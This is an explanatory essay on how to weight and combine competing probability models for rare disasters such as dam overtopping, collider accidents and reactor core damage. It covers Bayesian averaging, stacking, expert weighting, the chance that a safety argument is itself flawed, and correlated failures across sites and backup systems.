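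Bayesian model averaging is the correct method when the true model is on the list, which statisticians call the *M-closed* case. In the *M-open* case, they know that the true model isn't on the list and can't write it down. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that the method then moves all the weight to the single model closest to the truth as data accumulate. Suppose the dam's true flood rate is once in 300 years, which matches none of the four models, and 3,000 years of records contain ten floods. Bayesian averaging gives Model B 98% of the weight and puts the annual probability at about 1 in 860, nearly three times too low.

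The weights also depend on the starting distributions of the models' parameters. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Widening its starting distribution from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 100 hardly affects the fit, but it divides the model's weight by about ten. For flood or earthquake models, the choice of starting distribution can affect the weights more than decades of data.

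*Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) recommends the method for joint extremes, such as several rivers flooding at once. It argues that data are too scarce to check any one model and that no existing model is likely to capture every important feature of the tail. The first point is a good reason to average, but the second suggests that the problem is M-open (the true model is not among the candidates), which weakens the case for this way of setting the weights.

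### Stacking

*Stacking* chooses the weights that would have produced the best forecasts, without treating them as probabilities that a model is right. The analyst removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, and notes the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation, the analyst finds the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log(*w*₁*p*₁ᵢ + *w*₂*p*₂ᵢ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙᵢ)

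where *p*₁ᵢ is the probability that the first model gave to observation *i* when it was missing. This is the log score of the arithmetic pool on data that the models had not seen.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when the true model is not on the list. In one of their tests, the data came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, and the eight candidates had means at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the candidate with a mean of 3. Stacking blended several candidates and forecast better except in very small samples. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a theoretical justification for stacking. If a true model exists but nobody can use it directly, stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision as data accumulate.

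In the 3,000-year example, stacking could give Model A 26% and Model B 74%, for an average of exactly 1 in 300. With a realistic record, stacking gives absurd answers. After 30 years without a flood, the lowest flood probability scores best, so Model D gets all the weight and the estimate is 1 in 100,000. If a flood comes the next year, the observed rate of 1 in 31 is higher than any model's, so Model A gets all the weight and the estimate rises a thousandfold. The Bayesian average rises only from 0.23% to 0.88% because the starting weights limit the change.

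Richer data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Yao and colleagues warn that the weights can be unstable in small samples, and found that their shortcut for the leave-one-out step performed poorly with fewer than five observations per parameter. *Model selection in extreme value regression for estimation of changes* (2026) tried stacking on 100 simulated samples in a study of extreme desert temperatures, and the weights of some models varied widely from sample to sample. The stacked average had a typical error of 3.98 in the estimated change, compared with 3.06 for picking a single model in each sample. The comparison favours picking a single model, because the rule for picking it had been tuned to minimise this error.

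Stacking suits cases with plenty of data and no true model among the candidates. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes it for a system in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models, since none of these is likely to be exactly right.

### Performance weighting

Cooke's *performance weighting* was designed for experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity and for about ten *calibration questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. The analyst scores each expert for statistical accuracy and informativeness, the same two measures Cooke used to compare percentile averages with pools, and bases the expert's weight on the product of the two scores.

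Accuracy affects the product far more than informativeness does. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the 5th percentile, one above the 95th, and four in each of the two middle bands. The usual test gives an accuracy score of 0.83. The second expert gives narrower ranges, so three true answers fall below the 5th percentile, three above the 95th, and two in each middle band, and the score is about 0.002. Even if the second expert's answers are three times as informative, the first expert gets about 150 times as much weight. Such overconfidence is common. Only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's collection of studies passed this test at the 5% level.

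The method works without any record of the disaster, and it doesn't need any expert to be right about everything. But it assumes that experts who judge their uncertainty well on the calibration questions also do so on the disaster. A hydrologist may estimate last winter's river levels very well and still have no special insight into a flood that nobody has seen.

### Weights earned on ordinary days

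All the methods that learn weights from data have the same weakness. Models of a hazard are easiest to compare on ordinary events, but they disagree most about extreme ones. A model that predicts ordinary events slightly better can therefore determine the combined estimate for extreme events, even though that advantage is little evidence that it predicts them better.

Suppose one river model gives each day's water level a probability that is on average 1% higher, in relative terms, than a rival model's. After two years of daily readings, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight relative to the rival's by about 1,400. If the rival were Model A and the other three models fitted equally well, the dam's average flood probability would fall from 0.28% to about 0.04%, even if the river had never come near the top of the dam in those two years.

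Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel (2017), in *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules*, measured the effect in stock market data. They combined 18 models of daily returns on four stock indices, using data from 2000 to 2013, and refitted the weights each day to the previous 750 forecasts. One set of weights maximised the log score over all days, as stacking does. Another used a score concentrated on the worst quarter of days, and a third gave every model the same weight. For each set, they computed the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days (the 99% value-at-risk) and counted how often the actual loss was larger.

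| Index | Breaches expected | Weights fitted to all days | Weights fitted to the worst quarter | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 18.6 | 31 | 25 | 21 |
| Dow Jones | 18.7 | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| FTSE | 18.8 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Nikkei | 17.7 | 19 | 18 | 11 |

On the S&P 500, the weights fitted to all days produced 67% more breaches than expected, an excess that is hard to attribute to chance. They failed at least one of two statistical tests on each of the two American indices. The tail-fitted weights passed both tests on all four indices, and equal weights failed them only on the Nikkei, where they were too cautious. The FTSE results go the other way, but chance could easily produce differences that small. Opschoor and colleagues conclude that weights should come from the tail. The table also supports equal weights, which had 71 breaches in total, the closest to the expected 74.

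Their paper shows how the error arises with an artificial example. Returns follow a lopsided curve, with a standard deviation of 2 for losses and 1 for gains. The two models are symmetrical around zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Fitting the weights to all the data gives the models two thirds and one third, because the second model describes gains well. Fitting them to the tail of losses gives the first model all the weight. The true chance of a loss greater than 6 is 1 in 560. The combined estimate is 1 in 1,110 with weights from all the data and 1 in 740 with weights from the tail, which is better but still too low.

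If models were scored only on the disasters that happened, one that always predicted disaster would win. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes scores that emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One of these, the censored likelihood score, which Opschoor and colleagues used, works like the log score when the outcome falls in the tail. On all other days, it depends only on the total probability that the model gave to staying out of the tail, so a model that constantly predicts crashes loses points on every calm day.

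These scores still need data in the tail. In the stock-market study, the tail was one day in four, about 187 days in each window. For a flood that would overtop a dam, such a score could use the wettest years on record, but even those may be far from the event. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) found a similar limit in simulated data. Averaging over several choices of where the tail begins improved the fit to ordinary values, but the single best choice did better in the tail.

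Earthquake engineers can't avoid this problem in regions with few earthquakes, where instruments have recorded only weak shaking and engineers must choose among models built elsewhere from stronger earthquakes. In *On the Testing of Ground-Motion Prediction Equations against Small-Magnitude Data*, Beauval, Tasan and colleagues (2012) had 191 French recordings, all from earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or below. To find out whether a ranking based on such data would hold for larger earthquakes, they used data from Japan, which has many recordings of both small and larger earthquakes. They ranked eight models on random samples of about 190 recordings from magnitudes 4 to 4.9, and again on about 1,200 recordings from magnitudes 5 to 7.

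The ranking hardly changed from one sample of small earthquakes to another, so the sample was large enough. But the ranking held only partly for the larger earthquakes. Two of the three best models kept their places, while a model by Cotton and colleagues moved into the top group and one by Chiou and Youngs dropped out. On the small earthquakes, the Cotton model had scored about 2.5 and the Chiou and Youngs model about 2.0. Each extra point on this scale halves the average probability a model gives to a recording. Over 190 independent recordings, Bayes' rule would turn that half-point gap into odds of 2^95 to 1 against the Cotton model, which later ranked among the best. The recordings are not independent, because each sample came from only 11 to 18 earthquakes, but even a small fraction of that evidence would have removed the model from the average.

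### Counting the same model twice

The weights also depend on who is on the list. Suppose three consultants each submit a flood model that is a copy of Model D under another name. With equal weights, the average over the seven models is

(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 4 × 0.00001) / 7 = 0.0016

so the annual probability falls from 0.28% to 0.16%, although nobody has learned anything about the river. Model A's weight has dropped from a quarter to a seventh. The geometric pool falls further, from 1 in 3,150 to about 1 in 13,900. Three copies of Model A would instead raise the arithmetic pool to 0.59%.

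Bayesian model averaging doesn't correct this if every model on the list starts with the same weight, because identical copies predict the record equally well and each gets as much weight as the original. Yao and colleagues added copies of one of their eight candidate models. As they added more, Bayesian averaging put more weight on that candidate and its forecasts got worse, while stacking gave the same forecasts as before. Stacking depends only on the range of forecasts that the models can produce together, which a copy doesn't widen. For Bayesian averaging, they point to "dilution" priors, which give smaller starting weights to models that closely resemble one another.

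The storm-surge study shows how easily this happens without exact copies. Wong and colleagues stress that models with a changing surge pattern received about half the weight, 58% at Delfzijl. But three of the four models were of that kind, so they started with 75%, and the data moved weight away from them. If the analyst instead gives half the starting weight to the constant-pattern model and splits the other half among the three changing-pattern models, those three end with only about 32%, so the conclusion about whether surges are changing at Delfzijl depends partly on the number of variants.

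The remedy is to assign weights to the distinct ideas first, then divide each idea's weight among its variants. For the 13 hurricane models from RMS, that would mean first weighing the natural cycle against cooling by airborne particles. Deciding which ideas are distinct takes judgement, since models can share data as well as theory. The three best models for larger earthquakes in Beauval and colleagues' test all relied mainly on Japanese recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models would be. Grouping also can't correct an error that every model shares.

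## Allowing for errors that all the models share

A weighted average of the models' probabilities always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If every model leaves out the same route to disaster, no choice of weights can add it. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of Lloyd's of London, whose insurance models for New Orleans left out the possibility that the city's levees might fail. Averaging many such models would not have accounted for the flood of 2005.

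Averaging people's judgements has the same limit. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of the chance of global catastrophe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They warn that large groups often share biases and can reinforce them, so a bigger group may predict worse.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its authors can't include the chance that they have made a mistake they don't know about, so the reader has to add it. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

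P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is the law of total probability, applied to whether the argument is sound instead of to which model is right. In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. So

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

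which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed all along. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible gets the same correction, because its zero also depends on the argument being sound.

Weighting competing models accounts for only some of the ways an argument can fail. Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built from that theory is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question being asked.

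Theories, models and calculations have all failed in serious work. In the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, American designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Four flood models that share a theory of rivers, a set of gauge readings and some computer code could all be wrong for any of these reasons.

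### How often careful work contains errors

No one has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields.

| What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|
| Journals retracted a biomedical paper | 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals get | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug | 1 to 2 in 100 |
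| A statistical result in *Nature* or the *British Medical Journal* contained an error | 11 in 100 |
| An audited spreadsheet contained an error | about 88 in 100 |

These rates measure very different things. The retraction rate leaves out flaws that nobody noticed, but more than a third of retractions are for misconduct. The errors in the two journals were mostly slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely overturn a conclusion. Ord and colleagues treat 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for one simple calculation and as a likely minimum for a whole argument. That seems fair for a long argument that few people have checked, but the evidence isn't good enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten.

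### The collider safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it could make a clump of *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues argued in 1999 that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If such collisions made dangerous clumps, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe. The group put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

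Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. They also point to a flaw in the safety case that went unnoticed until the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom showed in 2005 that our planet's survival is weak evidence of safety, because a destroyed planet has no observers. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

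The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, changed several times, as the legal scholar Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate, through a process that physicists had predicted but never observed. The next year, a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis, which Giddings and Mangano published in 2008.

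Giddings and Mangano used three layers of argument. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay at once. Any that didn't would be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They gave no probability of disaster, concluding only that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In a talk, Mangano put the chance that one particular star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible at below 10^(−40).

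Ord and colleagues praise the layered argument but ask what would make the risk acceptable. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think nobody can assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

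The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this is very weak evidence about risks of one in a million. Also, on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so the Earth's survival so far would not rule one out.

### Why very low estimates rise and middling ones don't

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it. But when the reported probability is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. The table applies their two 1-in-1,000 figures to other reported probabilities.

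| Reported probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10^(−40) | 1 in a million |

Once the reported figure falls well below one in a million, making it smaller changes nothing. Extremely high estimates fall for the same reason.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though no one can show that doing so won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that people can know probabilities below one in a million, as lottery operators do. A lottery's mechanism is simple and has been tested many times, while the 30-step argument about strange matter was neither simple nor repeatedly tested.

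They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance raises a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### A second argument

Independent arguments for safety can shrink the correction quickly. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, the possibility of flaws would then add one in a billion to the risk instead of one in a million.

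But flaws in arguments about the same hazard are often related, because the arguments use the same data or the same physics. Suppose a flaw in one argument makes a flaw in the other 10% likely. Both then fail once in 10,000 cases, and the correction is one in 10 million, a hundred times larger than with unrelated flaws. The three layers of the black-hole argument rely on different facts, which makes shared flaws less likely, but the same two authors assembled all three. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and assigning a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They think this could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

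### The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed

The weakest point in the method is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is, yet the corrected figure is almost proportional to it. If that probability is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the corrected risk is 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in a million, the corrected risk is 2 in a billion, barely above the report's figure.

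If an argument for safety is flawed, you are left with the estimate you would have made without it. An argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw can therefore lower that starting estimate by a factor of 1,000 at most. Someone who already thought the collider harmless ends with a tiny probability of disaster, while someone who started at 1 in 10 ends with at least 1 in 10,000. The formula can't settle their dispute, but it does show that they disagree about the starting estimate and not about the physics in the report.

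Flawed arguments also often have true conclusions. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that discusses Ord and colleagues' paper, collects examples from mathematics. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* reportedly said that most new results were true, although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers and could repair all of them except a late attempt at a famous problem. The repaired safety case for RHIC fits this pattern. But mathematicians pick theorems they have good reason to expect are true, while people writing a safety report may instead pick the conclusion their employer needs. Johnson notes that all five members of the LHC safety group came from CERN's theory division, and that one of CERN's leading theorists called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

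The journalist Ronald Bailey, quoted in America's Future's *Why the world won't end, part 8*, replied to Ord that such collisions have been happening in the universe for billions of years without disaster, and cited Tegmark and Bostrom's one in a trillion. That estimate also depends on an argument being right, so it needs the same correction. Bailey's broader point is stronger, because the cosmic-ray evidence would still hold despite most mistakes in a paper about black holes, and so it lowers P(X | not A). The evidence isn't conclusive, because cosmic-ray collisions throw debris out at high speed, while a collider's head-on collisions can leave debris moving slowly enough to stay on Earth.

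Johnson accepts Ord and colleagues' argument, and borrows error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 to describe an upper limit on the risk from the LHC. The actual risk would be that high only if a flawed report guaranteed a disaster, which Johnson says it doesn't. He suggests that judges look instead at how simple the safety argument is and whether its authors have a stake in the answer. These questions are probably more useful to a court than a made-up probability.

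Ćirković's *Small Theories and Large Risks* (2012) considers the reverse case, in which an improbable theory predicts a catastrophe with high probability. By the same arithmetic, a theory with a 1-in-100,000 chance of being true that makes disaster 50% likely adds 1 in 200,000 to the total probability of disaster, however low the risk under the accepted theory.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

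Risk estimates for the Space Shuttle can be checked against experience. In 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues took NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and applied it to the Shuttle as it was at each earlier launch. They estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett then estimated the risk that a careful analyst could have calculated without knowing about the two accidents, which was a little over 2% for the first flight. The risk calculated with hindsight was about five times the risk from known causes before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th.

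The hindsight figures may be somewhat too high. At 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only about 12%, and analysts who have just seen an accident may give its cause too much weight. But estimates made before the first accident included 1 in 35, from a 1983 study that drew on failure data, and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, from a 1982 study that relied on engineering judgement. If 1 in 12 is right, the lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000, was too low by a factor of more than 800.

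Engineers knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. A risk estimate can therefore include every cause and still be badly wrong. Risk also doesn't always fall as engineers learn more. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, debris strikes increased and the total risk rose by about 80%.

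Benjamin and colleagues found that the gap between a rocket's initial risk and its risk from known causes depends on how new the technology is. The initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes for the early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. There was almost no gap for Delta, which reused an earlier rocket's design with its worst parts replaced. Across the programmes, the chance of failure halved about every 40 flights as engineers fixed the faults that failures exposed.

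The factor is similar for nuclear reactors. A major American study in the 1970s put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, four times the study's estimate. Three accidents are a small sample, but if the study's figure had been right for all those reactors, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. However, the study covered American reactors, and one of the three accidents was at Chernobyl, where the reactor design was quite different.

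Benjamin and colleagues recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the permitted limit, with a wider margin for new designs and rushed programmes. A margin of a factor of 3 to 10 is reasonable for a rocket whose calculated risk is 1 in 50. It is too small to help with a reported risk of one in a billion, because the possible error is far larger than the estimate.

### Adding "none of these models" to the dam

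For the dam, an analyst can make the same allowance by adding a fifth entry to the list, "none of these models". It needs a weight *w* and an annual flood probability *q* to use if all four models are wrong. The new average is

(1 − *w*) × average of the models + *w* × *q*

The table compares the effect on the four-model arithmetic pool's estimate of 1 in 360 with the effect on Model D's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

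| Weight of "none of these" | Flood probability if none is right | All four models | Model D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 364 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 351 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 267 | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 398 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 286 | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 100 |

When the average includes all four models, most reasonable choices for the new entry barely change it, because Model A's estimate is already high. In two rows the new entry lowers the average. An analyst who trusts only Model D gets answers from 1 in 92,000 to 1 in 100, depending on two numbers that can't be derived from the model.

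The analyst should estimate separately any causes that can be named. Suppose all four models describe the river but ignore the chance that the spillway gates jam. If jammed gates have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an overtopping each year, including them adds about 0.1 percentage points to every model's figure. That takes Model A from 1% to 1.1% and Model D from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990. The entry for "none of these" then covers only the remaining causes. The analyst can use the rate at which comparable dams overtop for any reason as *q*, and can use how often later reviewers found something important missing from studies of this kind as a guide to *w*.

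The allowance for shared errors works only with arithmetic averaging. Giving the new entry a weight of 10% and a flood probability of 1 in 100 raises Model D's estimate to 1 in 990 with arithmetic averaging, but only to about 1 in 50,000 with geometric averaging. In Ord and colleagues' example, geometric averaging would raise one in a billion only to one in 986 million, which removes nearly the whole correction.

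The dam's history limits how high *q* can reasonably be. Suppose the analyst starts with all four models, a weight of 10% on "none of these" and a *q* of 1 in 10. After 30 years without a flood, Bayes' rule cuts that weight to about 0.5%, so "none of these" adds only 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk instead of 1 point. With a *q* of 1 in 100, the weight falls only to about 8%.

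## From one event to many: sites, years and backup systems

If exactly one of the four flood models is right and each is equally likely to be, 0.28% is the correct annual probability for one dam in one year. Treating that average as a known probability causes errors when it is reused for fifty dams, a hundred years or three layers of protection. The expected number of floods is still correct, but the chance of several floods together is not, because a model that is wrong about one dam is wrong about all of them.

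### Fifty dams in one year

Suppose an owner has fifty similar dams on separate rivers, the same model is right for all of them, and floods at different dams are independent given that model. The owner should expect 50 × 0.0027775 = 0.14 floods a year, or about one every seven years, whether the analyst averages the four models' probabilities first or carries their disagreement through the calculation. Carrying it through means calculating the chance of each number of floods under each model, then averaging the four results.

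| Floods in one year at 50 dams | Every dam given the average | Disagreement carried through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| One | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Two | 0.83% | 1.9% |
| Three or more | 0.038% | 0.35% |
| Five or more | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 27,000 |

Reusing the average probability understates the chance of three or more floods in a year by a factor of nine, and of five or more by a factor of 115. Model A accounts for 99.9% of the chance of three or more. If Model A is right, the owner can expect a flood somewhere about every two years, and at least three floods in 1.4% of years. Under Model B, the next most pessimistic, three or more floods would occur in only about 1 year in 53,000.

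The shortcut also slightly overstates the chance of at least one flood, giving 13.0% instead of 11.2%. Both methods give the same expected number of floods, so the one that puts more floods in the same year must have fewer years with any flood.

A flood at one dam also raises the estimated risk at the others. If one dam floods and the other 49 stay dry that year, Bayes' rule increases Model A's weight from 25% to 85%, and the estimated annual risk at every dam goes from 0.28% to 0.87%. An owner who treats 0.28% as known would repair the flooded dam and see no reason to check the rest.

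The variance of the number of floods has two parts:

Var(floods) = *n* *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) + *n*(*n* − 1) Var(*p*)

Here *n* is the number of dams, *p̄* is the average probability, and Var(*p*) is the variance of the four models' probabilities. The first part is chance variation and the second comes from the disagreement between the models. For 50 dams the two parts are 0.138 and 0.043, so chance variation is larger. For 5,000 dams they are 13.8 and 438, because the second part grows with the square of the number of dams.

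This undermines the usual reason for insuring many properties, which is that bad luck in one place offsets good luck in another. In the earlier example, an insurer covered 400,000 dams at $1 billion a flood. Each model was true of a quarter of the dams, and claims came to about $1,111 billion nearly every year. If one model is instead true of all the dams, yearly claims will be about $4,000 billion, $400 billion, $40 billion or $4 billion, depending on the model. These four figures still average $1,111 billion, so the premium is unchanged.

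Using the average to set reserves can hide the risk of very large claims. There is a one-in-four chance that Model A is right, in which case claims exceed $1,200 billion every year. An insurer using the average would calculate that they exceed that amount in only about 1 year in 250. Selling more policies of the same kind wouldn't help, because the insurer would be pricing them all with the same possible mistake.

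The shortcut is exact if each dam's correct model is unrelated to the others'. Real collections of sites probably fall between that case and one where the same model is correct for every dam. Two dams by the same designer on similar rivers share more of their uncertainty than an earth dam and a concrete one on different continents.

### Two reactors on one site

Separate sites can also fail together for physical reasons, such as a storm that reaches several rivers. An analyst has to allow for this as well as for a shared mistake in the model.

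Risk studies of nuclear plants have traditionally covered one reactor at a time, although many sites have two or more. Interest in joint accidents grew after Fukushima in 2011. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) estimates the risk at an American site with two nearly identical reactors. It puts the chance of damage to one reactor's core at 1 in 8,000 per year of operation, and to both cores at about 1 in 77,000. If the reactors failed independently, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be 1 in 64 million, so shared causes make damage to both about 800 times as likely.

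Earthquakes account for 53% of the two-core risk, and loss of the cooling-water supply accounts for another 25%. In the analysis, the strongest earthquakes, with shaking above 1.5 times the force of gravity, always damage both cores if they damage either. This result depends partly on the assumption that the reactors' earthquake failures are fully linked. Cooper and Kuritzky regard that assumption as cautious, but preliminary calculations suggested that a more detailed treatment would change the result little.

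These estimates cover causes that the analysts could name. Suppose the analysts had overestimated how much shaking a particular tank can survive. Both reactors have that tank, so both estimates would be too low, and so would the figure for two cores. Adding more shared causes to the model wouldn't correct this.

### Identical barriers

The largest errors come from multiplying an average probability by itself. Suppose a chemical plant has several identical valves, any one of which can stop a leak. Four equally weighted models give the chance that a valve fails when needed as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Given the true failure probability, the valves fail independently.

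| Valves that must all fail | Average multiplied by itself | Disagreement carried through | Understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 360 | 1 in 360 | – |
| Two | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 39,600 | 3.3 times |
| Three | 1 in 47 million | 1 in 4 million | 11.7 times |
| Four | 1 in 17 billion | 1 in 400 million | 42 times |

Each failure is evidence for the most pessimistic model. If the first valve fails, the second valve's chance of failing rises from 0.28% to 0.91%. If the second also fails, the third's chance rises to 0.99%. Squaring or cubing the average leaves out this increase because it uses 0.28% for every valve.

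The size of the gap for two valves follows from the definition of variance:

E[*p*²] = *p̄*² + Var(*p*)

This is the covariance rule from the chain of six steps, with the same unknown number in both places. The squared average leaves out Var(*p*), which grows as the models disagree more.

Reusing the average therefore makes backups look more effective than they are. Squaring the average makes a second valve appear to cut the risk 360-fold, when it actually cuts it 110-fold. A third valve cuts the risk by a further factor of about 100. A plant could appear to meet a demanding safety target by adding identical valves, even though most of the remaining risk came from the possibility that the whole type is poor.

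A second barrier of a different design would do better, even if it were no more reliable on average. Suppose its failure probability has the same four possible values and weights, but learning the value for one design doesn't change the weights for the other. Multiplying the averages is then correct, and the chance that both barriers fail is 1 in 130,000 instead of 1 in 39,600.

Testing helps more with identical valves than the squared average suggests, because testing one valve gives evidence about all of them. If one valve works 300 times in a row, the weight of the most pessimistic model drops to about 2%, and the chance that two valves fail together falls from 1 in 39,600 to about 1 in 490,000. This assumes that the tests resemble a real emergency, but a valve that opens in a clean workshop might still stick after ten years of corrosion.

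### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers call this dependence the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It links the analyst's reliability estimates for similar components, because those estimates come from the same records. If the records make motor-operated valves look too reliable, the analyst will overestimate the reliability of every such valve in the plant.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, credit a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan with describing it. The NRC issued the guidance as NUREG-1855. It covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which calculate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances of component failures. One example uses data from the 1981 paper for two valves side by side, where the system fails only if neither opens.

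Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. An analyst who ignores the correlation between the two valves' uncertain failure probabilities would square that mean and put the probability of both failing at 2.25 in a million. The correct figure is the mean of the squares, 6 in a million, which is 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also understates the uncertainty in the result, making its standard deviation about seven times too small.

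The remedy is a small change to the Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst groups the components whose failure rates come from the same data, and in each run the computer draws one value for the whole group and uses it for every component. If it draws a separate value for each valve, the mean again comes out as the square of the average, however many runs there are.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain the failure rate is and how many similar failures an accident needs. Analysts often describe an uncertain rate with a lognormal distribution and give its width as an *error factor F*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. If *k* such components must all fail, multiplying the mean by itself understates the risk by a factor of

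exp(½*k*(*k* − 1)σ²), where σ = ln(*F*) / 1.645

| Error factor | Two components must fail | Three must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | 360 times |

The last figure relies heavily on the far tail of the assumed distribution, where there is little data, so its exact size means little.

A plant's total risk is the sum of the risks from many possible accidents, only some of which require several similar components to fail. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates how much of the total risk those accidents can make up before the shortcut matters. With an error factor of 3, the error in the total stays below 10% if accidents involving two such failures make up less than about 18% of the risk. With an error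 factor of 10, their share must be below about 2%.

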